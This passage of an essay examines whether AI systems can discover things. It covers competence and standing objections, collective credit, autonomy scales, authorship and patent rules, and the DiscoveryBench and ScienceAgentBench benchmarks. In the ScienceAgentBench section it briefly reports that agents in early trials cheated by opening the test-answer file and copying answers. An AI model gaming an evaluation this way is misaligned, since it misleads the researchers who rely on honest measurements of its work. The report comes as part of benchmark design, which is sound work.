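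Duede and Friedman credit the AI system with this discovery because the human researchers "could not have gotten there alone". That reason cannot be sufficient, because Bell Burnell could not have found the pulsar without a radio telescope, and nobody thinks the telescope discovered it.

They do try to exclude ordinary tools. They say a calculator only speeds up the search for answers that people could already reach in principle, whereas the AI system "figured out" how to bridge the gap. But in principle, people could also have written down a million scoring rules and tested each one by hand. If the standard is what people can do in practice, some ordinary computing also goes beyond it. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough for any map by having a computer check well over a thousand arrangements, far more than they could have checked reliably by hand,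 and people credit the proof to them, not to the computer.

A more convincing difference is that Appel and Haken's computer followed steps they had set out, while the language model proposed rules that nobody had specified. The model's proposals also had to be good enough for the search to make progress. If the system had instead made random changes to the code and found the same rule after trillions of attempts, it would have filled the same gap in knowledge, but it would be much less natural to say that it had figured anything out. The phrase fits the real case because the language model was good at writing plausible code, which is a kind of competence.

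The gap account can probably exclude calculators only if it again requires some competence from the finder, though it need not require much. The finder must notice what is unusual, or propose promising answers, well enough that the result is more than luck. Bell Burnell met this standard, unlike the farmers. The packing system also met it, though people supplied the problem, the scoring and the rest of the program.

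### Who discovers a protein's structure

AlphaFold, which predicts a protein's folded shape from its amino acid sequence, is a harder case. Its predictions can be new and important even though the program follows the same procedure for every protein.

Duede and Friedman imagine a future version of AlphaFold that correctly predicts a structure, P2, that current techniques can't determine. Another automated process then designs a drug around P2 that cures hair loss. They think it would be natural to talk about "the discovery of P2" and strange to insist that P2 was found but not discovered. Since AlphaFold has none of the abilities on the Cognitivist list, they conclude that none of them is necessary for discovery.

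It would be natural to say that P2 had been discovered, but that does not tell us who discovered it. The same question arises with the real AlphaFold. Krenn and Champion (2026) recount in *Philosophy of Autonomous Science* that John Jumper and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AlphaFold. The prize was for a method of predicting structures, and it does not settle whether they, the program or somebody else should get credit for any particular structure the method predicts.

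Duede and Friedman deny that AlphaFold would merely be "turning the crank" in this case, because nobody understands the principles by which these proteins fold. This seems wrong, since a chemist who uses a reaction that nobody can explain is still following a recipe. If anyone can type in a sequence and get the same structure, running AlphaFold is routine, even if nobody can explain why it works. The packing system is a better candidate for a discoverer, because it searched for an answer and changed direction when its attempts did badly.

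To count as a discovery, a prediction also has to be correct. Duede and Friedman reply that a prediction can be a discovery, and point out that Peter Higgs and François Englert won a Nobel Prize for the "theoretical discovery" of how some particles acquire mass. However, the prize citation also mentions that experiments had confirmed the particle they predicted. Zakharova, in *The Epistemology of AI-driven Science*, notes that scientists mostly use AlphaFold's predictions without testing them first, in work such as drug design, where experiments come much later. The imagined case avoids this difficulty by assuming that P2 is right. In practice, somebody has to find out whether a prediction is right, and that person may have a better claim to the discovery than the program.

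### Models that explain their results

The language models of 2026 can give reasons why their results matter, which AlphaFold and the packing system could not do, and this considerably weakens the competence objection. One reply is that a model's stated reasons may not be the ones that produced its answer. Duede and Friedman acknowledge this but add that human scientists often don't know how they reached an idea either. August Kekulé, for example, is said to have found the structure of benzene after dreaming of a chain of atoms like a snake biting its tail.

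The reply has little force in mathematics, because a proof sets out why the result is true. Anyone can check the argument for the spanning-tree algorithm without knowing how GPT-6.2 Astra arrived at it. Under the competence principle, a finder can qualify by reasoning in a way suited to the field, and it is hard to see what more the model would have to do. Hidden reasons matter more with experimental data, where a model might rely on a chance pattern in one dataset and then give a sensible explanation unrelated to how it reached the result.

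Meta-reflection is harder for current systems. *Autonomous Scientific Discovery via Iterative Meta-Reflection* (2026) describes DiscoPER, which proposes hypotheses about a dataset and accepts only those that also hold in data it has set aside. It periodically reviews its accepted claims together, looking for neglected variables and for hidden factors that could explain several claims. This reflection on findings improved the system's results, but Bergamaschi Ganapini's principle requires reflection on one's own competence. The AI Scientist often labelled its ideas as new when they were not, and the agents in LabBench mostly failed to recognise which parts of their knowledge were relevant.

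The standard of understanding should not be set too high for machines. Kepler discovered his third law even though he at first rejected it. He later found his mistake, however, so the case shows only that a discoverer can misjudge a result for a while.

The objection that AI lacks general knowledge is much weaker now than it was for AlphaGo, since one language model can write proofs, analyse DNA data and plan experiments. The abilities that Stuart looked for in 2019 are also less unusual now. Chen, Grimm and colleagues write in *Machine understanding* that large language models appear to have some understanding of language. A current model can easily list what a person might mean by "I'm fine".

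But broad performance can mislead, as Halina shows with a crow called Betty. In 2002 Betty became famous for bending a straight wire into a hook to reach food, seemingly with an understanding of what hooks do. Researchers later found that wild crows of her species make hooked tools naturally, so she may have been following a routine. The same doubt applies more widely to a language model, because it was trained on so much text that its users can rarely be sure a problem is new to it.

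Philosophers have also tried to say what would count as understanding in a machine. According to Krenn and Champion, Henk de Regt and Dennis Dieks proposed that people understand a phenomenon when they have a theory whose typical consequences they can recognise without exact calculation. For example, someone who understands gases knows that heating a sealed can will raise the pressure inside. The test concerns what someone can do rather than what understanding feels like, so it could in principle apply to a machine. It is awkward to apply in practice because computers do everything by calculating. Krenn and Champion therefore prefer to ask whether a machine can teach what it knows.

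Their own work suggests that something can be discovered before anyone understands it. Krenn's programs design quantum physics experiments, including some that no human physicist had been able to find. It usually took people weeks to understand why such a design worked, as it did with a new way to entangle photons in 2017. It would be odd to say that the method remained undiscovered during those weeks, although nobody had yet discovered why it worked. Lucas Harrington made a similar distinction between finding the CRISPR-like enzyme system and learning what it does, which he said would be the real discovery. Both are discoveries, but only the second clearly requires understanding.

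### Standing in a scientific community

Duede and Friedman report that some scientists and theorists raise a different, social objection. They appeal to a standing principle, under which a finding is a discovery only if the finder has the standing to present it to the relevant scientists. Standing might mean having others' trust, taking part in the exchange of reasons, or having the right credentials. On this view, the people who built the packing system discovered its rule.

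Duede and Friedman consider the doctor Ignaz Semmelweis, who found that hand-washing reduced deaths from puerperal fever, an infection that killed many women after childbirth. Other doctors rejected his work, but he was a doctor too, so he had some standing. For a real counterexample, Duede and Friedman imagine an outsider who has none, makes a discovery and meets the same rejection. The example is persuasive because, if others later confirmed the result, they would say that the outsider had discovered it and nobody had listened.

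They prefer a more conciliatory answer. They accept that most current AI systems lack standing, but consider this an accident of history and see few principled reasons to keep withholding standing from them. They also allow that the discoverer may be a group of people and machines, as the philosophers Elinor Clark and Donal Khosrowi have suggested.

Whether standing is so easy to grant depends on what it involves. A community could decide to give an AI system credentials, and ScientistTwo's agents already answer their reviewers' criticisms with new experiments. Responsibility is more difficult because, as Pennock argues, nobody can hold an agent morally responsible for its work. Stuart, in *A New Account of Pragmatic Understanding* (2025), builds responsibility into one kind of understanding. A person has this understanding only if they are responsible for having the relevant skills and,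 in science, developed them in a way that deserves praise. Developers train a language model's skills into it, so it may not meet this condition however capable it becomes. That is a good reason not to admire GPT-6.2 Astra as we might admire a mathematician, but a weak reason to say that someone else found the algorithm.

Duede and Friedman say that an AI system could make a discovery without being a scientist or deserving a prize. People already separate making a discovery from winning a prize. Hewish received a Nobel Prize for the discovery of pulsars and Bell Burnell did not, yet she is widely agreed to have discovered them. Scientific American reports that only living people, organisations and institutions can receive the prize, so an AI system is ineligible whatever it finds. Being a scientist also involves work that no single discovery requires, such as reviewing papers, training students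 and answering for mistakes.

Even if discovery does not require the abilities on the Cognitivist list, science still needs someone to have them. A researcher who can explain why a result matters helps others decide whether to spend time on it. A system that produces hundreds of papers in a week without explaining why they matter leaves everyone else to sort them. *AI Scientists as Engines of Discovery* (2026) says that machine discoveries will have to be put into a vocabulary that human scientists can "recognize, understand, and value".

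Krenn's group has tried to do this in quantum optics. In 2021 it introduced Theseus, a program that represents experiments as graphs and removes every part a design does not need. Krenn and Champion say physicists can usually understand its solutions immediately. In one case they saw at once why a design for producing entanglement worked, and they themselves extended it to more complex quantum states.

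## The view that credit is shared and autonomy has degrees

Theseus found a design that physicists then extended, so the program and the people each did part of the work. The facts do not seem to require choosing one of them as the discoverer. One alternative is to divide the credit among everyone and everything that contributed. Another is to ask how autonomous a system was, rather than whether it was autonomous.

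### Discovery by a collective

In 2022 the philosophers Elinor Clark and Donal Khosrowi argued that most discoveries belong to a collective, which can include machines. They opposed what they call the agent-centred view, in which a single scientist or small team uses special abilities to do the important part of the work, and everyone is either a discoverer or part of the background.

Clark and Khosrowi ask us to imagine Eric, a research assistant who knows no biochemistry. He follows instructions to calculate the distances between the amino acids in a protein and the angles of their bonds, then gives the structure to the lead researcher, who judges whether it matters. Eric is much better at these calculations than anyone else on the team, and without him the team could not have found the structures nearly as fast. It seems wrong to call him a key discoverer, because other people wrote the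 procedure and interpreted the results, but it also seems wrong to treat him as a mere tool. They conclude that contributions to a discovery come in degrees, and that we should treat AlphaFold the same way as Eric.

If anything, the comparison understates AlphaFold's role. Eric applies a procedure that somebody gave him, but nobody wrote the rules AlphaFold uses to turn a sequence into a structure. It learned them, using a method its developers chose.

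Supporters of the collective view can also reply to the Cognitivists that somebody in the collective has to understand the result and see why it matters, but not every member has to.

Clark and Khosrowi propose six features for deciding who belongs to a collective and how much credit each member should get. The table applies them to the Claude agents that found the CRISPR-like enzyme system.

| Feature | Question | The Claude agents |
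|---|---|---|
| Relevance | How much difference did the contribution make? | A great deal, because they picked the pattern out of 1.9 billion protein clusters |
| Redundancy | Could someone or something else easily have made it? | Perhaps, because Mestre says his team had already found the pattern |
| Time and effort | How much work went into it? | 949 sessions over 21.5 hours |
| Directness | Was the work part of this discovery, or did it support research in general? | It was part of this discovery |
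| Originality | Did it produce a new idea or method? | They recognised the enzymes as part of a larger system, but did not find out what the system does |
| Leadership and independence | Did the contributor set the direction and work without detailed instructions? | They worked independently, but people set the direction |

No single feature is necessary or sufficient for belonging to the collective, and there is no formula for combining them. The agents do well enough on most of them to belong. The scientists who wrote the brief belong for their leadership, and those who tested the RNAs belong for supplying the physical evidence. The people who built the protein database are a borderline case. Clark and Khosrowi compare such people to a mechanic who keeps the magnets of a particle accelerator cold. She may be very hard to replace, but her work isn't aimed at any particular discovery.

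This view answers Harrington's objection fairly well. The agents can get much of the credit for finding the pattern, even though nobody has yet earned credit for explaining what the system does. We don't have to decide whether the pattern or the explanation is the real discovery.

Redundancy is the least convincing feature. Newton and Leibniz each invented calculus, so its invention didn't depend on either one, but that is a poor reason to give them less credit. Clark and Khosrowi point out that at least seven scientists had noticed penicillin's effect on bacteria before Fleming, and suggest that AlphaFold might even deserve more credit for protein structures than Fleming does for penicillin. Many readers will take that comparison as a reason to doubt the feature. In the enzyme case, redundancy would reduce the agents' credit because of work by Mestre's team that, according to Anthropic,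 the agents never saw.

Time and effort is also an awkward criterion for machines. Clark and Khosrowi count AlphaFold's heavy use of computing power in its favour, but by that reasoning a less efficient program would deserve more credit for the same result.

It is also unclear how far back a collective extends. The Riemann hypothesis is the claim that all the important zeros of a certain function lie on one line. In August 2026, when the hypothesis was still unproved, Claude raised the proven minimum share of those zeros on the line from 41.6% to 67.2%. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem* attributes the paper reporting this result to an unreleased version of the model. According to Anthropic, Claude combined two recent lines of work with a paper that Enrico Bombieri published in 2000. Bombieri's paper was relevant and hard to replace, but he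 wrote it long before language models could do mathematics. Most people would cite him without calling him a co-discoverer. The indirectness of his contribution is one reason to do so, but none of the features determines where citation should end and membership in the collective should begin.

Clark and Khosrowi accept that people will keep disagreeing about such cases. They also say that those involved in a discovery are often best placed to know who contributed what. Relying on their account is reasonable for a university laboratory, but riskier when a company is describing its own product. In the enzyme case, Anthropic built the agents, wrote the brief, held the records and announced the result.

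### Six levels of autonomy

Only the last of the six features is about autonomy, and it combines setting the direction with working unsupervised. People usually judge how independently a system worked on a scale. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* uses a six-level scale that ranks systems by how much people intervene.

| Level | What the system does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| 0: No scientific autonomy | Performs only the calculations, searches or conversions that someone explicitly requests | Formulate the question, hypotheses, experiments and conclusions |
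| 1: Task autonomy | Does one bounded task, such as analysing data, finding papers or optimising a given function | Define the task, provide the inputs and interpret the result |
| 2: Workflow autonomy | Combines several tasks, and may propose hypotheses or experiments | Control the research programme and step in repeatedly to select, approve or transfer information |
| 3: Closed-loop autonomy | Chooses and runs experiments, analyses the results and updates a model, within a fixed question and range of experiments | Set the objective, the available actions and the limits |
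| 4: Research-programme autonomy | Forms subsidiary questions and hypotheses, tests them, combines the results and reports them, within a broad field | Set high-level goals, resources, ethical limits and points for review |
| 5: Open-ended scientific autonomy | Identifies important problems, creates new concepts and methods, and carries out long programmes of research | Do not intervene in the discovery process |

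The Chalmers yeast laboratory fits level 3 best. People fixed the form of its hypotheses and what its robots could do. Within those limits, it chose and ran its own tests. It went a little beyond level 3 when it used an unexpected result to work out what to test next.

King says a system's autonomy must be reported separately from its performance, its range of fields, its error rate and the importance of its discoveries. A level 3 system might make an important discovery while a level 5 system produces trivial or incorrect work.

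Other scales mix autonomy with ability. *Scaling Laws in Scientific Discovery with AI and Robot Scientists* (2025) compares systems at level 3 to undergraduate and master's students and those at level 4 to PhDs and professors, and reserves level 5 for fully autonomous systems that outperform people. Such a scale has no level for a system that runs unsupervised for a month but does poor work, or for a brilliant one that works under close direction, which is roughly what many mathematicians now have.

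*Toward Trustworthy Autonomous Science* (Ferreira da Silva, Abolhasani and colleagues, 2026) describes a simpler scale with three steps: tool, analyst and scientist. A tool is a system that carries out well-defined tasks under direct supervision. An analyst conducts analyses within boundaries that people set, and a scientist forms hypotheses and proposes new lines of inquiry on its own. A tool corresponds roughly to King's level 1, an analyst to levels 2 and 3, and a scientist to levels 4 and 5.

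The two scales don't match for systems that have ideas but cannot test them. Co-Scientist forms hypotheses and suggests new directions, so it arguably counts as a scientist on the three-step scale. On King's scale it is at level 2, because people have to choose among its hypotheses and do the experiments. The three-step scale gives most weight to who has the idea, whereas King's gives more to who carries the inquiry forward.

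*AutoResearch AI* (2026), a survey from May 2026, uses five levels:

- L0: people do all the research.
- L1: people lead, and AI helps with limited tasks such as searching the literature or drafting text.
- L2: AI carries out substantial parts of the research, but people verify the results and decide whether to accept them.
- L3: AI coordinates most of the work, and people supervise and deal with exceptions.
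- L4: AI completes ordinary research without needing people, although institutions may still audit it.

The survey does not treat any current system as a mature example of L3. According to the survey, connecting more stages of research is not enough to reach that level, because a system also has to produce credible results without people routinely checking each important step.

### Why The AI Scientist is at both level 2 and level 4

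*AutoResearch AI* places The AI Scientist at L2, while *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) places it at L4. The two surveys appeared within months of each other and do not disagree about what the system does.

Ding and colleagues define L3 as linking several stages of research, from idea to report, and L4 as using the results of one step to determine the next. The AI Scientist uses results in this way when it continues with its most promising experiments. Under the scheme in *AutoResearch AI*, this is not enough for a high level, because people still have to judge whether the system's papers are valid, new and good enough to accept. The two schemes differ only because the first requires feedback for a high level and the second requires independence from human judgement.

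Ding and colleagues qualify their L4 category by distinguishing "mechanical" loops from "validated" ones. They call The AI Scientist's loop mechanical because the system's own scores determine what happens next. A loop is validated only if an outside check, such as a physical measurement, leads the system to revise a scientific hypothesis. Of the nine systems they place at L4, only CAMEO, a materials system that predates language-model agents, has a validated loop. Yet they also report that people's part in CAMEO's work included approving individual steps, so a system can reach L4 while still under close human supervision.

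The table shows how four surveys and scales classify three well-known systems.

| System | Source | Level | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI Scientist | *AutoResearch AI* | 2, where 4 is the highest | People judge and accept the results |
| The AI Scientist | Ding and colleagues | 4, where 5 is the highest | Results determine the next step |
| Co-Scientist | *AutoResearch AI* | 2, where 4 is the highest | People judge and accept the results |
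| Co-Scientist | *From AI for Science to Agentic Science* | 3, where 4 is the highest | It counts as an autonomous scientific partner |
| A-Lab | *Benchmarking Autonomy in Scientific Experiments* | 5, full autonomy | It forms hypotheses, runs experiments and updates its model |

Different definitions explain the placement of Co-Scientist less well. *From AI for Science to Agentic Science* reserves level 3 for systems that can carry out the entire cycle of discovery independently, including the experiments. People did the experiments that tested Co-Scientist's hypotheses, so by the survey's own definition, the 2025 system looks more like level 2.

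A-Lab, the automated materials laboratory, is another doubtful case. *Benchmarking Autonomy in Scientific Experiments* (2026) says its scientific loop runs entirely without human supervision. But people gave A-Lab its field and its equipment, so King's level 3 seems to fit it better. A high level of autonomy also does not guarantee a sound result. Ferreira da Silva and colleagues describe a correction to a widely cited materials paper, evidently A-Lab's. The correction explained that the "novel" compounds were new to a prediction platform, not necessarily to science, and removed one compound that had leaked from the training data.

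Even people using the same scale may disagree. Ding and colleagues had a second person classify ten of their systems without seeing the first person's answers. The two agreed on the autonomy level for only half of the systems, but they agreed 90% of the time on what code and other material the developers had released. The second person read only the abstracts, so agreement would probably be higher if both had read the full papers. Still, the disagreement is a good reason not to rely on a one-level difference between systems.

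### What one number hides

The more basic objection to these scales is that a system can be very independent at one stage of research and not at all at another. GPT-6.2 Astra's work on minimum spanning trees seems to belong at King's level 1, since people defined one bounded task and dealt with the result. The Chalmers laboratory is at level 3, but the model's ideas were far better than the laboratory's. King can accept this because he says the levels do not measure scientific merit. But anyone who uses them to judge how close a system is to being a discoverer would rank these two in the wrong order.

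According to *AutoResearch AI*, searching the literature, drafting and coding have been fairly easy to hand over to AI systems, while checking results, rejecting weak ideas and taking responsibility for conclusions have not. An overall autonomy level has to either average these tasks or be based on one of them, which is why The AI Scientist has been rated both level 2 and level 4.

Ding and colleagues partly avoid this problem by looking at five things separately before they assign a level: who chooses the problem or next action, who judges the evidence, who runs the experiments, whether results change the hypotheses, and whether there is a record that others can inspect. A reader who knows that The AI Scientist ran its own experiments and that people selected the papers learns very little more from its level.

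An autonomy level can also mislead when it describes a model instead of a particular use of that model. In *Evolving Roles of LLMs in Scientific Innovation*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) sort systems into assistants, collaborators, scientists and evaluators, and stress that the same model can have different roles in different settings. Claude is an assistant when someone asks it to find errors in their code, as Sandra Laurentino does with a similar chatbot, but it is much more independent during a 21.5-hour search. It makes little sense to give Claude an autonomy level without saying what it was doing and what tools it had.

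Scales are more useful for deciding how much autonomy to allow. *Benchmarking Autonomy in Scientific Experiments* calls full autonomy an unacceptable risk at large facilities shared by many research groups, where a failed experiment can be very expensive, and recommends lower levels. A manager making this decision needs a simple rule about when a person must approve an action, regardless of who will get credit for the result.

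### Who answers for shared work

Sharing credit can also make it hard to assign blame. If a hundred people and several AI systems each contributed a little to a result that turns out to be false, each person can say that the mistake was in someone else's part. If the mistake was in an AI system's part, there may be nobody to blame.

Clark and Khosrowi consider a related objection, that giving credit to machines is pointless because they cannot appreciate it or use it to get a job. They reply that credit also records who did what. If a ghostwriter wrote most of a paper, giving all the credit to the named author would be misleading however the ghostwriter felt about it. Similarly, leaving out an AI system gives people credit for work they didn't do. They suggest separating credit that records contributions from credit that serves as a reward, and the second kind could still go only to people.

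This is a good answer about credit, but it leaves open who should answer for mistakes. Clark and Khosrowi approve of the philosopher Haixin Dang's proposal to distribute responsibility among a group's members when the work is distributed. That may be fair among people, but it works badly when one member is a program because, as Pennock argues, nobody can hold a program morally responsible.

The better solution is to assign responsibility separately from credit. A scientist can truthfully say that a model had the main idea and still take responsibility for the paper. Khanna, Putterman and Song did this with the spanning-tree algorithm. The objection is therefore a reason not to assign responsibility by share of credit, but it doesn't undermine the collective view as an account of how discoveries happen.

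Promising to answer for a result is more demanding for a person who did not produce it, because they have to check it well enough for the promise to mean something. In some fields, this may take nearly as long as doing the research.

### Journals and patents

Journals have mostly kept authorship for people. In 2023 the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, whose recommendations many medical journals follow, said that chatbots should not be listed as authors because they cannot be responsible for the accuracy, integrity and originality of the work. The committee already required each author to contribute substantially, help to write or revise the paper, approve the final version and agree to be accountable for it. A language model can plausibly meet the first two requirements but fails the other two. The Committee on Publication Ethics, which advises journals in all fields, took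 the same position that year. Both bodies ask authors to disclose how they used AI.

The rules determine who is accountable, but they can make a by-line misleading about who had the ideas. A disclosure in the text can correct this if it specifies what the AI contributed. "We used an AI tool" is too vague, because it could describe either a spelling check or the spanning-tree proof.

In 2022 a federal appeals court ruled that American patent law also requires a human inventor. Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist, had applied for patents that named his AI system, DABUS, as the only inventor.

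In February 2024 the US Patent and Trademark Office said that an invention made with AI could get a patent if a person had contributed significantly to it, and it used the test for joint human inventors to decide what was significant. In November 2025 it replaced that guidance with a version that compares AI systems to laboratory equipment and software. The office now considers whether a person conceived the invention, meaning that they had a definite idea of the complete invention in mind, and it uses the test for joint inventors only to compare people with one another.

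This is almost the opposite of the collective view, since an AI system counts as equipment whatever it contributes. It becomes hard to apply when a system supplies the whole idea. Suppose a company asks a model for a molecule that blocks a certain enzyme, and the model returns one that works. Somebody who only states a goal has not normally conceived the means of reaching it, so it is unclear who the inventor would be. The company would then have a reason to exaggerate what its chemists did. Mathematicians don't have this incentive because nobody can patent a theorem, which may be one reason some of them have been so frank about AI.

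### The paper signed by Claude

The paper that Anthropic posted on 2 December 2026 takes the other approach and names Claude as its only author. It settles the invariant subspace problem, which mathematicians had worked on since the 1930s. Reflecting a flat plane, for example, keeps the mirror line in place. The problem concerns a standard kind of space with infinitely many dimensions, called a Hilbert space. The question is whether every linear transformation that stretches lengths by no more than some fixed factor must keep some smaller closed subspace, other than the single point zero, within itself. Claude constructed a transformation that does not, so the answer is no.

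Antipov (2026) reports in *5 страниц против столетия исследований* that an internal research version of Claude found the proof on 14 November, and that Anthropic's mathematicians then confirmed it was correct and helped improve the presentation. The general idea of building the transformation from blocks came from a paper OpenAI published in October, but Claude found a different way for the blocks to interact. On the collective view, OpenAI's work therefore has a claim to some of the credit, and Anthropic's mathematicians have a smaller claim for checking the proof and helping to present it.

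The by-line is accurate about who found the proof but less useful to a reader who wants to know which person will answer for it. A journal that followed the 2023 recommendations could not publish the paper with Claude as its only author. Anthropic's mathematicians could sign it instead, but they would be putting their names to a proof whose ideas were not theirs, as Khanna and his co-authors did. If they were equally clear about this, readers would know both who had the idea and whom to ask about it. That seems better than a by-line with only Claude's name or one that hides Claude's part.

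The missing human name matters less here than it would in biology, because nobody has to take the proof on trust. *GCY's audit of Anthropic's claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) reports that the formal version passed three separate proof checkers and that the statement it proves matches the original problem. The mathematician Cătălin Badea has also published an explanation of the construction for human readers. A paper on a drug's effects would have no such check, so readers would depend much more on the people who ran the trial.

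Some mathematicians want publication venues that record more than a list of authors. In *ProofForum*, Trombetti (2026) imagines an AI system that proves a theorem after hundreds or thousands of prompts from someone who chose the problem, guided the search and selected the final argument. He proposes a forum where mathematicians could examine and correct such results and work out who contributed what.

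Hexagon, the repository that hosts Claude's paper, already does a little of this, though it does not review papers for correctness. Its listings name the person who contributed a work, and can carry separate labels for whether people wrote most of the text and how much of it a person understands. A listing could therefore show that a paper has a human contributor, text written mostly by AI and a proof that someone fully understands, which a traditional by-line cannot show.

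## Benchmarks that supply the question and the data

The people who build a benchmark decide in advance who does what, whereas Hexagon's labels record this after the research is finished. In DiscoveryBench and ScienceAgentBench, both from 2024, the builders choose the question and supply the data, and an agent does the analysis.

### How DiscoveryBench turns a finding into a question

*DiscoveryBench* (2024), by Bodhisattwa Prasad Majumder and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) and elsewhere, measures how well language models can carry out data-driven discovery. It contains 264 tasks based on more than 20 published papers in fields such as sociology, economics, biology and archaeology, along with 903 artificial tasks.

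To build the real tasks, the team started from public datasets and tried to reproduce the analyses in papers that had used them. This took up to 90 hours per dataset and failed about 30% of the time. They also looked through 785 entries in Zenodo, a public archive of research data and code, and could use only three. The benchmark therefore contains only findings that the team managed to get from the data. An agent never has to recognise that its data cannot answer the question, although the team's failures suggest that such cases are common in practice.

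Each reference answer is a hypothesis with three parts:

- The context is the set of conditions under which the hypothesis holds, such as "for men over 30".
- The variables are the quantities or categories involved, such as age and income.
- The relationship is how the variables are connected, such as "one rises in proportion to the other".

The builders hide one part of a hypothesis and ask a question whose answer is that part. For example, one hypothesis is that socioeconomic status affects college completion more for women than for men. The builders hid the relationship and asked how socioeconomic status affects college completion for women compared with men. The question already includes the groups and the quantities, so the agent only has to find how they are related.

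If the variables had been hidden, the question might have been what affects college completion more for women than for men. This would be much harder to answer, because the agent would have to search the dataset for possible causes.

When a question asks about a relationship, people have already picked the quantities for the agent to compare, roughly as they did for BACON. The agent still has more to do than BACON did. It has to work out which columns measure socioeconomic status, clean the data and choose a suitable statistical method. Some tasks come in two versions, an easy one that supplies people's body mass index and a hard one that supplies only their height and weight.

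For the 903 artificial tasks, a language model invented a hypothesis on one of 48 topics, along with formulas connecting its variables. The builders used the formulas to generate data, then added errors, missing values and irrelevant columns. They could make a task harder by putting more steps between the columns the agent sees and the answer.

Ai2 now describes DiscoveryBench as a test of how well language models "reproduce published findings". That is more accurate than the benchmark's name, but not entirely accurate. While reproducing the papers, Majumder and colleagues noticed other hypotheses that the data supported but the papers had not reported, and they included some of these as reference answers. An agent that finds one of them has found an unpublished result that the team already knew.

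### The hypothesis match score

Agents answer in ordinary sentences, so Majumder and colleagues used a version of GPT-4 as a judge. The judge splits the agent's answer and the reference answer into separate claims, then pairs the claims that apply to the same context. It compares each pair using the F1 score, 2PR/(P + R), where P (precision) is the share of the agent's items that are in the reference answer and R (recall) is the share of the reference answer's items that the agent found.

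The judge calculates one F1 for the contexts and, for each matched pair of claims, another for the variables. It also gives each pair a relationship score, which is 100 if the agent's relationship is the same as the reference, 50 if it is broader but includes it, and 0 otherwise. For *m* matched pairs, the hypothesis match score (HMS) is:

HMS = context F1 × (1/*m*) × Σ (variable F1 × relationship score)

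Suppose the reference answer is that income rises in proportion to years of schooling and parents' income in cities, but depends on neither in the countryside. An agent answers, "In cities, income depends on schooling."

- The agent's one context is correct, but it found only one of the two. P is 1 and R is 1/2, so the context F1 is 2/3.
- In the matching claim, it named two of the three variables and nothing irrelevant. P is 1 and R is 2/3, so the variable F1 is 0.8.
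- "Depends on" is broader than "rises in proportion to", so the relationship score is 50.

The hypothesis match score is 2/3 × 0.8 × 50, or about 27.

Everything the agent said was true, but it scored only 27 because the formula multiplies the three measures, so a few omissions lower the score sharply. For the same reason, an average of 25 does not mean a quarter of the answers were right. In the 2024 tests, 44.2% of the best model's answers scored above zero, and many of those were presumably only partly right.

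The formula also penalises extra findings. If the reference answer makes one claim, and an agent states it perfectly but adds a true claim about another context, the context F1 falls to 2/3 and the score falls from 100 to 67. This is reasonable when the aim is to answer a particular question, but people would want an autonomous discoverer to notice things they had not asked about.

But the formula can also give vague answers too much credit. When a question leaves out only the relationship, an agent can copy the context and variables from the question. If it then says that one variable "affects" the other, the judge could reasonably give it 50, even if the agent has analysed nothing.

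### The results in 2024

Majumder and colleagues tested Meta's open model Llama 3, GPT-4o and an earlier GPT-4 model, each in several scaffolds. The table gives the average scores on the real tasks.

| Scaffold | How it works | GPT-4o | GPT-4 | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NoDataGuess | Guesses from the question and a description of the data | 0.0 | 4.7 | 11.5 |
| CodeGen | Writes all its code at once | 15.5 | 16.3 | 12.1 |
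| ReAct | Alternates between reasoning and running code | 15.4 | 15.6 | 13.5 |
| DataVoyager | Divides the work among a planner, a programmer, an analyst and a critic | 15.4 | 13.9 | 11.5 |
| Reflexion | Works like CodeGen, but learns its score and tries again | 24.5 | 19.5 | 22.5 |

The best system scored 25%, according to the paper's abstract. That system was Reflexion with GPT-4o, which had oracle feedback. The researchers told the agent its hypothesis match score after each attempt, and it could make up to three attempts. A scientist analysing new data has no such feedback, because nobody yet knows the correct answer. The best agent without this feedback scored 16.3.

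Analysing the data added at most 2 points to Llama 3's score. It scored 11.5 without seeing any data and between 11.5 and 13.5 in the three ordinary scaffolds that let it do so. GPT-4o scored 0 without the data, but only because it refused to guess.

The researchers included the test without data to measure how much the models remembered from published papers, which is a form of contamination. Llama 3 may have remembered some of them, but it could also have guessed that people with more schooling tend to earn more, or received partial credit for a vague answer. The score alone doesn't show which of these happened.

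The artificial tasks use invented data, which no model could have read about. GPT-4o's CodeGen score was nearly as high on those tasks (14.1) as on the real ones, while GPT-4's fell from 16.3 to 8.7. However, a language model wrote the artificial hypotheses, so another language model may find them easy to guess.

Agents did best on simple analyses. The best agent without oracle feedback scored 55% on tasks involving correlations and 0% on tasks that needed spatial analysis, ecological modelling or pollen dating.

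The researchers also gave DataVoyager extra domain knowledge for the archaeology tasks. The paper reports that the agent's score "jumps" from 9.9% with this knowledge to 17.5% without it. The labels are almost certainly reversed, because the sentence presents the change as an effect of adding the knowledge. If so, a few hints supplied by people nearly doubled the score, although the comparison covered only one agent in one field.

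### ScienceAgentBench grades the program

*ScienceAgentBench* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2024) requires an agent to write a working program instead of stating a hypothesis. Its 102 tasks come from 44 peer-reviewed papers in bioinformatics, computational chemistry, geography and psychology. Nine subject experts checked that the tasks were realistic.

Each task gives the agent an instruction, a dataset and a description of its files. In one task, the agent has to build a model that predicts whether a drug is toxic and whether regulators have approved it. In another, it has to work out from motion-sensor data when someone fell asleep and woke up. In a third, it has to map the parts of Toronto that fire stations cover poorly.

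The benchmark runs the program and checks its output against a standard written for that task. The drug model must reach a certain accuracy on data it has not seen, and the sleep times must be close to the reference answer. For figures such as the map, GPT-4o scores the agent's version against the original, and the score must be at least 60. Most of the grading therefore depends less on wording than DiscoveryBench's does, and an agent can pass with a different method from the one in the paper.

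In early trials, agents sometimes cheated. An agent asked to train a model could open the file containing the test answers and copy them, so the researchers replaced those answers with dummy values. Where possible, they also removed five items from each test set, so that code memorised from the original project would produce the wrong output.

Agents could also receive knowledge from the experts, such as a formula, an explanation of a scientific term or an example of using a specialised tool. The table shows how this affected three agents. Self-debug is a simple scaffold in which a model runs its program and fixes the errors, while OpenHands also lets it use a web browser and other tools.

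| Agent | Tasks solved without expert knowledge | Tasks solved with it | Programs that ran without it | Programs that ran with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, self-debug | 32.4% | 34.3% | 92.2% | 86.3% |
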